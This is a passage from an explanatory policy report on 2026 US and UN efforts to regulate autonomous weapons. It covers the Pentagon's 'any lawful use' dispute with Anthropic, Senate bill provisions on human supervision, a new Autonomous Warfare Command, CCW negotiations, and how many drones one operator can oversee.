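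Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

### Anthropic's limits on the use of its models

The memorandum also bears on a dispute over whether an AI company may restrict what the military does with its models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The government's reasoning is clearest in the June memorandum, which requires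 that no company be able to block, disable or secretly alter AI that troops depend on for their missions. Liang does not report Anthropic's reasons. One general safety argument for such a limit is that a developer may have good grounds to doubt how its model would behave in a weapon. Another is that "any lawful use" offers little protection when US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets. The opposing argument is that elected governments and commanders should decide the limits on force because they answer for its use. A restriction on fully autonomous weapons alone would not stop Claude from ranking targets for people to approve, as it did in the Iran war.

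### The Senate's provisions and a new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to Liang, the bill would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that human operators have adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

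Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could be the most useful part of the bill, since much of what is known about the Navy's drone boats and the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials. Three airmen died before the Army changed how crews used Patriot in response to its false tracks. With a shared record of near misses, the Army might have had an earlier warning.

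The bill leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" almost as open as the directive does. It would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Liang describes the committee as largely supportive of autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

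The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but with more discretion. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would pass Congress.

The Senate committee also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, responsible for joint training, doctrine and making different systems work together. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a similar one, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it does not pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate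 the authorities he already has, according to the memo.

The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building affordable uncrewed forces that can be produced at scale. That description includes neither supervision nor safety, but the command could improve both. As a single headquarters, it would be well placed to make rival companies' machines follow the same rules when they meet, and to pay for tests in which they operate together.

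### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Under the agreed approach, as the German foreign ministry describes it in heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, states would ban weapons entirely beyond human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

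The draft had earlier contained a stricter rule that required a person to check AI-identified military targets before a strike. The American and Russian delegations removed it during about 15 hours of amendments, according to RBC-Ukraine. The rule would have barred the leader's searching drone from attacking a truck unless she had checked the target first. It might also have covered the targets that software proposes to a headquarters.

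heise online reports that the agreed elements also lacked provisions on whether people can trace, predict and rely on what a weapon does. They left out the use of AI to select targets for people, as the Israeli army has done in Gaza. An instrument on those lines would therefore not have reached the list of targets that included the Minab school, whatever part AI played in it.

### Two more years

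The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (Anews quotes both remarks).

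The United States opposed binding rules and asked for five years instead of two. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation still looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States also told the conference that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Some delegates opposed a new treaty because they considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

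Russia rejected binding rules too, and the same diplomats accused its delegation of deliberately dragging out the talks. According to heise online, Russia used the consensus rule to block even the routine review of the convention's existing protocols.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It argues that the rules protecting civilians are difficult to follow with weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit. Under its proposal, the searching drone might still be lawful if it attacked only trucks and behaved predictably, but a version that searched for "armed men" would be banned.

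More than 100 states pressed for new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to conclude a treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives their main reason for urgency, which is that it may be too late to constrain these weapons once armed forces rely on them. The organisations also fear that nobody will be accountable for unlawful attacks.

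A larger number of states, 163, voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October to call for negotiations on an instrument. That is not the same as a ban, although heise online presents it as one in its headline. Germany's position illustrates the difference. The Guardian lists Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, while the German foreign ministry told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but could accept something else.

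A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the main military powers, which is the best argument for staying in a forum where both take part. But negotiations in that forum have already removed the human check on targets from the text, and two more years under the same consensus rule could weaken the text further.

### How many machines, what information and how much time

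The directive does not limit how many machines one person may supervise. Press accounts of the experts' elements mention no limit either, but they are only weak evidence that the detailed text contains none.

| | Machines per person | Information for the person | Time for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No number | The weapon's status, and which actions are the operator's and which the system's | No number; a supervised weapon must allow the operator to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
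| Senate committee's bill, as Liang describes it | None mentioned | Adequate monitoring data | None mentioned |
| UN experts' elements, as the press describes them | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The directive gives no number of seconds, but its definition of a supervised weapon implies a minimum time for the operator to intervene. The patrol leader in the opening example could stop one drone in time, but not two that raised an alert together. One drone would therefore fit the definition, but two of the same drone would not.

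Assigning more drones to each operator would not clearly trigger a new review. The Pentagon must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures do. The number of weapons per operator is not on that list, though officials could decide that a tenfold increase amounted to a new mission. Commanders must also use each weapon in line with its testing and training, so the instructions for a particular weapon could limit the number per operator, but the directive does not require such a limit.

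The information requirements have a similar gap, because they cover what the weapon is doing much better than what it is about to hit. A screen could correctly show that a drone was armed, in range and ten seconds from impact, but give the leader only the words "armed man" for judging the target.

A single limit on how many machines one operator may run would be a poor rule. The OFFSET commanders could direct 80 or 90 scouting robots because most of the robots could wait for attention, while two strike drones may be too many for one person. This is a good reason to keep the military-wide standard flexible, but the approval of each weapon should still state how many one operator may run, how long the operator has to stop an attack, and what the operator will be able to see of the target.
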